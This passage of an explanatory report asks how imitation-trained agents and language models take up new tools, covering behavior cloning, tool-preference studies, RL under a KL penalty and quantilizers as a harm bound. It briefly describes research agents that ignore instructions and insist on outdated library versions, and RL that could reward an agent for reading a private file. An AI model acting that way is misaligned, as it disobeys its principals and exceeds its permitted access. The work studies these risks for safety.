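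The most common misleading input is the policy's own last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call reliance on it the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. At a red light, a policy that always repeats its last action mispredicts only the frame in which the demonstrator sets off. When the policy drives the car itself, it never sets off, like the predictor that never switched arms. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when a demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the last action from its recent observations.

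In tests on six simulated robots, the clones received the two most recent sets of joint positions. A separate network was trained to predict each robot's next action from the previous nine, and its error was lower for the clone than for the demonstrator on all six, by factors of about 3 to almost 40. One two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same motion when it should have bent. Some clones of a running robot never started to move.

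As a remedy, Wen and colleagues trained the policy against a second network that tried to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation. The policy learned to hide whatever the next action didn't require. Average rewards rose by very different amounts:

| Simulated robot | Ordinary clone | Clone with the remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
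| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

A copycat policy, which tends to repeat its earlier actions, would be slow to start using a new tool, because it would have no earlier use to copy, and slow to stop once it had started. A forecast of tool use based on average frequencies would therefore be too high before the first use and too low afterwards.

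Larger models still have such problems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites recent findings that general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and that models that take both images and text respond little to changes in the wording. In the case the paper analyzes, copying the input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so more data can't stop the model from copying. Describing a new gripper to such a robot in words might therefore change its behavior very little.

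### Idle players and edited data

The same weakness can distort even how often an imitator acts at all. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI model that learned to play Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos didn't show which keys the players had pressed, so the team paid people to play while software logged their keys. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a second model to infer the keys from the frames before and after each action, then cloned the inferred actions.

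Human players press nothing and leave the mouse still in 35% of frames. Early versions of the clone often did so in more than 95%. Baker and colleagues don't give the cause, but idle frames come in long runs, so a clone that is slightly too likely to repeat its last action will stay idle for far too long. If people stop in 2.7% of active frames and start again in 5% of idle ones, they are idle 35% of the time. A clone that stops at the same rate but starts again in only 0.14% of idle frames is idle 95% of the time. Its overall idle frequency would then be wrong by 60 percentage points without any change in affordances.

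To fix this, the team deleted idle frames from the training data. Deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than deleting every idle frame. In Counter-Strike, Pearce and Zhu also removed periods when players stood still. Only about one in 207 frames contained a kill, so they also tried leaving out some of the sequences without kills. This raised an early version of the agent from 1.68 to 2.03 kills per minute.

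After such editing, training no longer rewards the model for matching the human rate. To forecast an imitator's behavior from action frequencies, we need the frequencies in the edited data, which developers don't always publish.

Frequencies also depend on which part of the game the data cover. In an hour of play starting in a new world, the Minecraft model made 0.19 crafting tables on average, while the paid players made 5.44. Some of this gap comes from a lack of skill, since making a table takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. But the online videos include long stretches from later in the game, when a player may already have a table. Baker and colleagues trained the model further on about 3,000 hours of video from the first minutes of new games, to match the situation they wanted to test.

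### Fixed and open lists of actions

Many cloned policies can't use a new affordance. The Counter-Strike agent outputs a probability for moving in each direction, jumping, reloading, firing and each of a set of mouse movements. It has no outputs for crouching, switching weapons, zooming or opening doors, so it can't crouch, however often the players in the records did.

A developer could add a crouch output later, but no training example would have set its parameters. How often the agent crouched at first would depend on their arbitrary starting values, so it would not be evidence about people.

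The form of the action list matters too. Baker and colleagues first gave each key its own independent probability. In their example, players in some situation either move forward and attack, or move left and drop an item, each half the time. Independent outputs can do no better than press each of the four keys with probability 50%. The policy then produces one of the two human combinations only 12.5% of the time, and presses nothing 6.25% of the time, although no player did that. With independent outputs, the Minecraft model likewise often did nothing, even though its training data no longer contained any idle frames. The team switched to a list of 8,641 key combinations, with a separate choice of mouse movement.

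That list still left out typing, which human players can use to search for a recipe. The agent could type six letters, because those keys also control movement and menus, but Baker and colleagues never saw it try to search with them. It found recipes with the mouse instead.

A policy that writes its actions as text has no such limit, because it can write the name of a tool that didn't exist when it was trained, and it gives every such name some probability. That probability need not resemble the rate at which people would use the tool. Experiments with language agents and renamed tools address whether it does.

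*Learning to Act Without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) describes another way to separate a policy from a particular set of controls. One network compares the frames before and after an action and compresses the difference into a short code. A second network predicts the later frame from the earlier ones and the code. Because the code is too small to hold a whole frame, it comes to represent roughly what the player did. Schmidt and Jiang trained these networks on videos of 16 games, without a record of the buttons pressed, then trained a policy to imitate the codes.

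The policy needed only a translator from codes to real buttons to play the games. With a translator trained on about 200 labeled examples, it did better than an ordinary RL agent after four million steps. In principle, a developer could give the same policy a new controller by training a new translator. But the codes describe only changes that occurred in the videos, so an existing code would fit a new button for jumping but not one for walking through walls.

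### Changed bodies and places

A new body can change what each action does, even when the list of actions stays the same. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that a motion one arm can make may be impossible for another. It lists changes of body among the main unsolved difficulties. A robot might choose the same action a person would and still drop the cup it is holding.

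A change to a robot's controller can be invisible from outside. Many cloned robots output a target position, and the controller pulls the joint toward it. The controller's two main settings are stiffness, which determines how hard it pulls, and damping, which slows the motion. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyzed how mistakes in the target position affect the robot's motion under these settings. In the simplest case, the same mistakes cause larger position errors when stiffness is higher and smaller ones when damping is higher. Two robots could therefore run clones with equal error rates on the recorded demonstrations and still fail at very different rates. The worse settings can even score better on held-out demonstrations.

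New surroundings can have a large effect as well. Pearce and Zhu took their best Counter-Strike agent, which had trained on a single map, and put it on three others with the same weapon and the same controls:

| Map | Kills per minute without new training | After 10 minutes of play data from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Dust2 (training map) | 3.72 | – |
| Inferno | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Mirage | 0.46 | 0.71 |
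| Nuke | 0.19 | 1.04 |

The agent kept between 5% and 12% of its original score. A version trained only on recorded play from Dust2 needed about an hour of data to reach 0.5, which shows that some of what the agent had learned carried over. But a forecast of its kill rate based on the first map would have been too high by a factor of eight or more. The agent had the same goal on each map but achieved it far less often, so an agent's success rate with a new tool doesn't show how often it tries.

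### Copying actions or inferring goals

People adapt to a new body or building more easily because they know what they are trying to do. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued that a machine should learn the goal too. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior. They argued that a reward describes a task more briefly than a policy does and carries over better to new conditions. For example, if someone moves a building's walls, the goal of reaching the exit still applies, even though turning left at the second corner may no longer lead there.

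Fu, Luo and Levine tested this idea in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained a simulated point to reach a target in a small maze, then moved the walls. They also trained a four-legged "ant" to run forward, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. After each change, they reused a policy learned by imitation without retraining it, and compared it with new policies trained in the changed conditions on rewards inferred from the original demonstrations.

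| What carried over | Score in the changed maze | Score of the disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Inferred reward for situations and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Inferred reward for situations only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| True reward, for comparison | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The imitation policy failed in both tasks. With a reward that depended only on the situation, the point did almost as well as with the true reward, and the ant learned to crawl forward on its hind legs. This advantage disappeared when the reward could also depend on the action. Such a reward can favor going left just because left led to the target under the old wall layout.

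The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents with inferred rewards could practice in the changed conditions while the imitation policy couldn't. Practice matters in theory too, since Simchowitz and colleagues show that inverse RL without further interaction is still subject to their exponential lower bound. Still, the experiment shows that demonstrations can contain enough information for a new body, even when the demonstrated actions are useless to it.

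However, inferring a goal doesn't preserve the demonstrators' action frequencies. If people take a shortcut 70% of the time, an agent that maximizes the inferred reward may take it every time. The inferred goal is also uncertain. Ng and Russell noted that many rewards explain any behavior, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good. The clerk's countersigned payments are equally consistent with the goal of paying suppliers correctly and the goal of not getting caught.

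## Can language models use tools absent from their training text, and do they favor the common ones?

How often a language model uses a new tool depends on whether it can write working calls (ability) and how often it picks the tool over the alternatives (preference). A model that never calls a new database tool may be unable to use it or may favor the old one. A forecaster needs to know which, because a few worked examples could quickly give the model an ability it lacks.

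### Learning a tool from the prompt

Language models can often learn a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. If it works like Bayesian averaging over the tasks a model learned in training, each example makes the tasks that fit it more probable. Suppose a task starts with odds of 1 to 10,000, and each example is 20 times as probable under it as under the alternatives. The task's probability is 44% after three examples and 94% after four. If training gave the task zero probability, examples can't raise it, unless the model can assemble the task from others it has learned. Whether in-context learning develops also depends on the training data. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), earlier work found that it emerges when rare items come in bursts, as words do in real text, and not when items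 occur independently of each other.

A model that has never seen a computer program allows a fairly clean test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave a series of such "vintage" models HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each vintage model had a modern counterpart with the same architecture, trained on web text that includes code. The prompt contained randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model got 100 attempts per problem. Its score was the share of problems it solved at least once.

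The vintage models scored far lower than their twins, but improved slowly and steadily with size. Levine and colleagues published the scores only as a chart. Its scale ends at 25%, so the twins were apparently weak programmers too. Every correct solution from the vintage models was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt.

In the most impressive case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copied the function with occasional random changes could also make this edit by chance. If the edit appears in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100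 attempts is 63%. Predicting the model's behavior therefore requires its success rate per attempt, because a score that counts one success in many attempts shows only what the model can do occasionally.

Talkie's lower coding score may come partly from a weaker model overall, as well as from the missing code. Its training text includes software transcripts of scanned pages, which contain many errors, and models trained on such transcripts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcripts of the same texts. Talkie also trailed its twin on tests of general knowledge, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. Some modern text leaked into the training data, since talkie can give details about the United Nations, but leaks would tend to raise its coding score.

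In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller, 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. They compared it with talkie on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. Their model scored 43% on the easier science questions and talkie scored 56%, but tests like these don't require a model to use anything unfamiliar.

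The writer Robin Sloan (2026) argues in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem, and that talkie can't really do so. If that is right, even perfect knowledge of what people in 1930 would have done with computers would poorly predict what a model trained to imitate them does. The comparison is a little unfair, because the person would presumably get weeks of practice and talkie got a handful of examples.

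### Reading the manual

Modern models can read the documentation that comes with most new tools. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested how well models could use documentation to program in five deliberately strange languages. In one of them, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The study gave 80 problems to five models, the newest of which date from early 2026, and included the language's full documentation in every prompt. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. The best result in any of the strange languages was 11%, and no model solved anything in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

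Public code in these languages is rare, but the languages are also designed to be hard, so the results don't isolate the effect of training frequency. The scores also don't follow how common the languages are. GitHub lists 2,028 projects tagged Brainfuck and only 86 tagged Befunge-98, but the best scores were 6% in Brainfuck and 11% in Befunge-98. Resemblance to a familiar language may matter more. In an earlier study that Sharma and Chopra describe, examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a compact language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

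Models can struggle with ordinary tools too. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two software libraries from 2024 that were too new for them to have learned. Even with an exact description of every function it needed, Llama 3.1 70B solved only 44% of the problems for one library in a single attempt, up from 36% without descriptions. DeepSeek-V3 went from 30% to 39%. Models left out functions they needed or called them incorrectly. One passed a single argument to a function whose description listed three. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of the libraries in use raised scores by 14 to 32 points over the scores without descriptions. Today's models program much better than these, so the exact gap is out of date.

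The scores without descriptions were above zero partly because models sometimes wrote equivalent code instead of calling the library. Someone who counted only library calls could easily have mistaken this for a preference.

### Renaming an agent's actions

Because training examples help so much, developers often fine-tune agents on recorded sessions of a stronger model using the tools, which is again behavior cloning. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether agents trained this way learn what the tools do or only what to type.

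Gu and colleagues used a method called PIPE, which changes only the names of the available actions, not their effects or the tasks. In one version, each action gets a synonym, so "click" becomes "press". In the other, each action gets a meaningless symbol. The prompt lists the new names and describes in detail what each action does. They applied PIPE to 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym, including online shopping, household chores in a text world, databases and word games. The table shows some of the scores, where higher is better.

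| Agent | Task | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Shopping (AgentBench) | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| AgentLM-14b, fine-tuned | Shopping (AgentBench) | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Household | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Household | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Science experiments | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Science experiments | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
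| Qwen3-14B | Shopping (AgentGym) | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Shopping (AgentGym) | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

Models without this fine-tuning were mostly stable, which suggests that the new names didn't make the tasks much harder. Fine-tuned agents, however, often lost much of what they had gained. On the household tasks, Qwen3-14B did worse with new names after fine-tuning than before it. Some agents had learned from the recorded sessions that people in this position type "click", and they kept typing it even after repeated messages that it was invalid.

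The pattern has exceptions. GPT-5-mini, which had no such fine-tuning, dropped from 36.2 to 1.3 on AgentBench's shopping task when symbols replaced the names. On AgentGym's version of the task, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score about ninefold, and the model kept nearly all of that gain when the names changed. Tool use learned by imitation can carry over to a changed interface, but a high score on the original interface doesn't show whether it will.

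Renaming a button is one of the mildest changes of affordance, since it makes no new action possible. An agent that can't handle a renamed button would probably also use a new tool poorly.

### Whether a model calls tools at all

An agent also needs some tendency to write tool calls. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compares two small Spanish-language models for computer security that share a design and a vocabulary. About 65% of the smaller model's training data was code and technical text, and roughly 0.1% was instruction examples. The larger model was trained mostly on web text, then on about 6 billion tokens meant to teach it tool use.

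The smaller model wrote well-formed tool calls in all six test cases and the larger model never did, although the larger one had far more training on tool calls and a frequency count would therefore suggest the opposite. Where a call should have begun, the larger model gave the marker that opens it a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The developer's usual benchmark did not show this difference. It scored the two models at 0.65 and 0.66 because it gave credit for merely mentioning a tool's name. A short round of retraining on more varied data, with larger updates, fixed the problem.

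The models differ in size, amount of training and order of training, so the comparison, which Santillana calls a natural experiment, can't prove that code made the difference. The results for unnecessary calls are more directly relevant to forecasting. On prompts that mentioned a security flaw or a command but didn't require a tool, the smaller model correctly refrained from a call only 9% of the time, and the repaired larger model only 17%. Santillana concludes that the smaller model calls tools at a base rate that hardly depends on the context, meaning it had learned something like a marginal frequency of calls rather than a conditional one.

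### Actions repeated in the prompt

The simplest hypothesis about preference is that models do whatever they have seen most. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it with Google's Gemma 2 models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. A model chooses among ten colored buttons with different average rewards, using a prompt that lists earlier choices and their rewards. The researchers filled this history with random choices, then repeated the last one up to 100 times.

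The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, whether or not its reward was high. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. Schmied and colleagues compare the small model's behavior to the copycat problem in robots trained by behavior cloning, and suspect that supervised pretraining causes it. But pretraining alone can't explain the behavior, since the larger model was pretrained too.

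The larger model instead settled too early on the best button it had found. In 50 rounds of playing by itself, it tried only about 65% of the buttons when there were ten and 45% when there were twenty. When told to use a standard algorithm that balances exploring against exploiting, it correctly worked out 87% of the time which button the algorithm favored. Even when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time.

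With ten or fewer repetitions in the prompt, RL fine-tuning reduced how often the small model chose the most frequent action from 70% to 35%. With many repetitions, the rate stayed high. Adding a reward for pressing untried buttons raised the fraction of buttons the model explored from about 50% to 70%. Making an agent try every button once at the start helped even more, and brought the 27-billion-parameter model close to the best algorithm.

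All these frequencies are counted within the prompt. How often "red" appears in the history of one game is unrelated to how often people pressed red buttons in the training text. A new tool added in the middle of a task has no earlier uses in the prompt, so the study suggests that a small model will tend to repeat the old tool, and a larger one will tend to stay with the old tool if it has worked. Making the model try the new tool once might change that.

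### Popular languages and libraries

Programming offers better evidence about the effect of training frequency, because models choose among languages and libraries whose popularity is roughly known. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) examined eight models from 2023 and 2024. When the prompt named no language, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of benchmark problems.

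Twist and colleagues also asked models to write the initial code for five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very fast. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language built for speed and safety. When the models were asked which language would be best for each project, their top recommendation matched the language they used most often in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

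The models' choice of libraries was similarly narrow. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across 525 tasks, and they imported NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt's instruction to use an external library may have encouraged this, but variations of the prompt gave similar results. In web server projects, 88% of responses used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer framework whose popularity was growing faster.

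These findings fit the idea that models favor what is common, but the models favor Python more than its share of GitHub would predict. Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub would contain much less than 90% Python. Twist and colleagues think the models' developers probably gave Python extra weight when choosing the training data, or encouraged it in later training.

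Another possibility is that Python's overall share of the code on GitHub is the wrong frequency to compare with. A short puzzle with a request for an explanation resembles tutorials and coding exercises, where Python may be much more common than in code generally. One of the benchmarks supports this. Its tasks have reference solutions in Java, with any mention of a language removed from the task descriptions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 54% of them and Python for 39%. Python's overall share hadn't changed, so something in the wording of the tasks evidently led the model to use Java.

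### When the popular choice is also the better one

A preference for common tools isn't necessarily a bias. Popular libraries tend to have better documentation and fewer undiscovered bugs, which is partly why they are popular. A model also writes more reliable code with tools it has often seen, so Python may be the right choice for the model even where an expert would choose Rust.

For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no product. According to Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, the agent chose Stripe for 64 of 70 payment systems and GitHub Actions for 152 of 162 systems that test and release software. Both products are very widely used and work well. An agent that copied the most common choice would probably give the same answers as one that carefully compared products, so results like these can't show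 whether the agent chose a product because it was common or because it was good.

A common option can become outdated, and models may still use it when it is no longer a good choice. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that models often write calls to versions of a library that no longer exist. Those calls fail, so their only advantage is that the old version is common in the training data.

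Popularity doesn't explain another result from the same survey of Claude Code. In 12 of 20 categories, the agent sometimes or often wrote its own solution instead of adopting a product, and this was the most common single answer overall. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* found that a later model, Claude Fable, chose outside products less than any model before it. One plausible reason is that human developers buy products to save weeks of work, while an agent can write the same feature in minutes. The developers' choices would then reflect a time constraint that the agent doesn't have. Later training may also have changed the preference directly. Either way, a forecast based on what developers usually install would have been wrong, and more so for Claude Fable than for earlier models.

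Library use in real projects is also more varied than the benchmarks suggest. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 3,988 external libraries in code changes written by agents. That number isn't directly comparable with the benchmark's, because it covers several programming languages and far more kinds of task. But a real project's existing libraries and conventions can steer an agent away from its defaults.

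### Changing the training frequency on purpose

To test whether frequency itself creates a preference, researchers have to change the frequency while keeping the tools equally good. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, did this with online services that software can call. They first assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of its members could handle. They ran each request five times so that every service appeared once at the top of the list of services.

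None of the seven models chose evenly among the services. An equal split would have required changing between 25% and 37% of a model's choices. The models also favored certain positions in the list, especially when they had no strong favorite among the services. The best predictor of choice was how closely a service's description matched the request, though this and six other features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted many choices, while changing only their names had a smaller and less consistent effect.

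Blankenstein and colleagues then continued pretraining Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens filled with the description of a single language-identification service. The model chose that service 0.6% of the time before this training, 12.2% after a third of it, and 12.8% at the end.

This experiment is good evidence that exposure can create a preference. Under Luce's rule, the service's weight relative to the others would have grown about 24-fold. But most of the effect came early, and the final share was below the 20% that an even split would give. A prediction based only on how often each service appeared in the new training data would have been almost 100%. The experiment covered one service and one fairly small model, and it varied how often the model read about the service, not how often it saw anyone use it.

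PIPE comes closer to varying use. In a second test, Gu and colleagues gave agents two names for every action, the one from the recorded sessions and a synonym, and both names worked. They measured the preference for the old name with a score they call Interface Reliance:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, and the two counts are how often the agent used each name in task $k$. A score of 1 means no preference. An agent that used the old name nine times and the new one once in every task would score 5. Gu and colleagues measured the same models before and after fine-tuning, so the change in score shows the effect of the recorded sessions.

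| Model | Household, before | Household, after | Science, before | Science, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.99 | 4.37 | 0.88 | 7.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 1.75 | 0.22 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 3.94 |

Fine-tuning increased the preference for the old name in every case, but only barely in a word game. The agents regularly used the synonyms, even though these never appeared as actions in the recorded sessions. A forecast from those sessions alone would have put their use at zero. On the household tasks, Qwen3-14B used the synonyms nearly as often as the old names. Both an action's frequency in the demonstrations and the prompt's description of the alternative influenced these agents.

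An agent with only a weak preference for the old name may still depend on it. AgentLM-70b used both names about equally on AgentBench's shopping task, with a score of 0.93, but its success on the task fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when only synonyms were available.

### Existing code and written rules

Experiments with newer coding agents suggest that nearby examples can outweigh a learned default. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, small programming tasks that could be done in two equally good ways, such as returning an identification number as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, all four agents favored the same option in each of six such pairs. When six existing files all used the opposite option, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 trials. The task description had told them to follow the existing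 code's conventions, which explains part of this result.

The instruction didn't specify which files the agents should follow when the files disagreed. In one condition, the three files that handled the same kind of data as the new feature used one option, and three files that handled another kind of data used the other, so each option had a frequency of 50% in the project. The agents chose the option from the more closely related files 96% of the time. They were following a conditional frequency, so a count over the whole project would not have predicted their choices.

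Zhu and colleagues found that a written rule changed which option coding agents used more than a code example did. They tested two agents on projects where all the existing files used an alternative to the target option. The agents produced working code with the target option in none of 60 trials without guidance, in 38 with a code example of the target, and in 59 with a sentence stating that the target took priority over existing code. A developer who adds a tool can therefore change how often an agent uses it with one line of instructions, without retraining the agent.

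Models may follow instructions less reliably over a longer task. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes research agents told to search for the latest version of each software library. When an experiment failed, the agent often attributed the failure to the libraries and went back to the versions it had learned in training, insisting those were correct.

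## How does reinforcement learning change what an imitator does with its tools?

Today's agents are imitators that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning (RL), so human action frequencies can predict an agent's behavior only to the extent that RL preserves the imitated distribution. For example, the AI company Reflection's Beam model made over 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of RL, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

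### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many RL recipes subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the agent close to the imitator it started as. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the imitator's probability of action $a$, let $r(a)$ be the reward for that action, and let $\beta$ (beta) be the penalty for each nat of KL divergence. An action here can be a whole episode of tool calls. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes:

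$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by an exponential of the reward and then rescales:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

This is because the objective, written in terms of $\pi^*$, is $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

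Suppose the imitator takes some action once in a million opportunities, the action's reward is 1 higher than any alternative's, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The action's weight relative to the alternatives grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Its odds go from one in a million to about 485 to 1, and the best policy takes it 99.8% of the time. The KL divergence from the imitator is then about 13.8 nats, so the penalty is about 0.69, which is less than the extra reward of about 1.

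The result depends heavily on $\beta$. The table gives the best policy's rate for an action with a reward advantage of 1.

| Imitator's rate | $\beta$ = 0.2 | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.02% | 2.9% | 82% | Over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 2% and 0.02% are the conditional and marginal frequencies of reading the private file in the office example. If training rewarded reading it, confusing the two would make a forecast badly wrong when $\beta$ is 0.2 but would barely change it when $\beta$ is 0.05. With the weaker penalty, an action that is a thousand times rarer needs only 0.35 more reward to reach the same final rate, so a forecaster would learn more from a rough idea of the rewards than from an exact human frequency.

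Under the formula, two actions with the same reward keep their old ratio exactly, because both are multiplied by the same number. If office workers email a colleague three times as often as they search old reports, and both methods produce equally good answers, the trained agent should still choose them at that ratio. Human frequencies should therefore best predict the agent's behavior for choices that don't affect the reward.

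### Rare actions and impossible ones

An agent can earn reward only for actions it tries, so RL can make a rare action common but can't reinforce one that never occurs. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which behavior the reward function evaluates.

Language models seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero, as the theorem on novel situations and the Mixtral experiment suggest. In practice, the number of attempts limits which actions appear. If every attempt offered the opportunity, an action with a probability of one in a million would appear about 100 times in 100 million attempts. An action with a probability of one in a trillion would have only a 0.01% chance of appearing in as many attempts.

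A missing affordance has the same effect as a probability of zero. If no training task includes the password to the private file, the agent never reads the file, however inclined it is to look, so it is never rewarded for doing so. RL therefore gives no direct evidence about a tool that a developer adds later. RL can still change how the agent uses that tool by changing habits that carry over from other tasks.

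Even when an action does occur, the best policy is only where training would end up if it ran long enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an equation for how fast a behavior spreads along the way. Let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that show the behavior and $L$ its log-odds, $\ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$. Then, approximately:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $g$ is the behavior's reward advantage, measured in standard deviations of the rewards for attempts at the same task, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for a given training recipe. The behavior becomes more frequent if $g$ is positive and less frequent if $g$ is negative. If $g$ is near zero, the behavior stays at the frequency it had after imitation.

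The factor $\pi$ on the right makes rare behavior spread very slowly at first. With the same $g$, a behavior that starts at one in a million takes about 18,000 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 2%. The imitator's frequencies can therefore greatly affect the result of a training run of limited length, even if they would hardly affect the final policy of an endless one. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* includes "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways a model's starting point shapes the outcome of RL.

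Reflection tested a companion equation, which predicts how much reward a model will gain, on 318 training runs after fitting the constant to a single run. The predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the model's best result in several attempts at each task. The equation for behavior also correctly predicted whether particular kinds of misbehavior would spread or decline under different rewards. These results are some evidence that developers can forecast the effect of RL from an imitator's frequencies if they also measure the rewards.

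Developers can make an action more frequent before RL begins. Reflection wanted Beam to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, but the model rarely declined anything, so the team fine-tuned it on examples in which about two-thirds of the responses were refusals to guess. RL then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same. How often people admit ignorance would not have predicted how often Beam finally declined, because Reflection chose both the starting frequency and the reward.

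### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to use an imitator's distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. If the agent maximizes a goal that doesn't mention market crashes, it may cause one by accident. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the possible actions by how well they serve the goal and keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction $q$ of the base distribution's probability. It then picks among those in proportion to their original probabilities.

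No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any measure of harm $c$ that is never negative, this gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

With $q$ at 1%, the quantilizer multiplies any expected harm by at most 100, including kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure. If an action has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in 10,000, however much reward it earns. A KL limit gives much weaker protection. This quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base distribution, and an agent constrained only by a 4.6-nat limit could take the same action 38% of the time.

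The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If the base is human behavior, people choosing in the same situation must cause little harm on average, so the relevant figure for a new tool is the counterfactual rate. If 5% of clerks would divert money when they could pay without a countersignature, a limit of 100 times that rate exceeds 100% and has no effect. A developer who uses an imitator as the base also has to trust its estimates of very small probabilities in situations that no record covers, where those estimates are least reliable.

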